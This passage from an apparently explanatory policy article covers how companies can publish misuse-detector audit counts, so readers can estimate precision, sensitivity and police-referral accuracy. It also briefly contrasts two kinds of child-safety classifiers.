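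| Bans, police referrals and successful appeals | How often the company acts, and some of its mistakes |

In the earlier audit of the example detector, reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and 9,000 unflagged ones. If the company reports that they found 83 cases of misuse in the first group and one in the second, along with the total numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, a reader can estimate precision at 8.3%, give or take about two percentage points, and sensitivity at about 89%. Because the reviewers found only one missed case, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 60% to nearly 100%. A reader can see this uncertainty only if the company publishes counts and not just percentages.

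Buyers also need to know how a detector works. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some classifiers learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second kind can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. Buyers typically cannot find out which kind a vendor sells.

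Companies have reasons not to publish these counts. Rodriguez and colleagues say that firms fear criticism and legal liability if they admit to misses. A company may also worry about helping people evade its detector, but the counts in the table don't show which words or images trigger it.

For police referrals, the company also has to ask the police what they found. Some police forces will not answer, so the company should publish the number of unknown outcomes too. If the police judged 90 of 200 referrals to be credible threats, dismissed 30 and did not report back on 80, then between 45% and 85% of the referrals were correct by the police's judgement.
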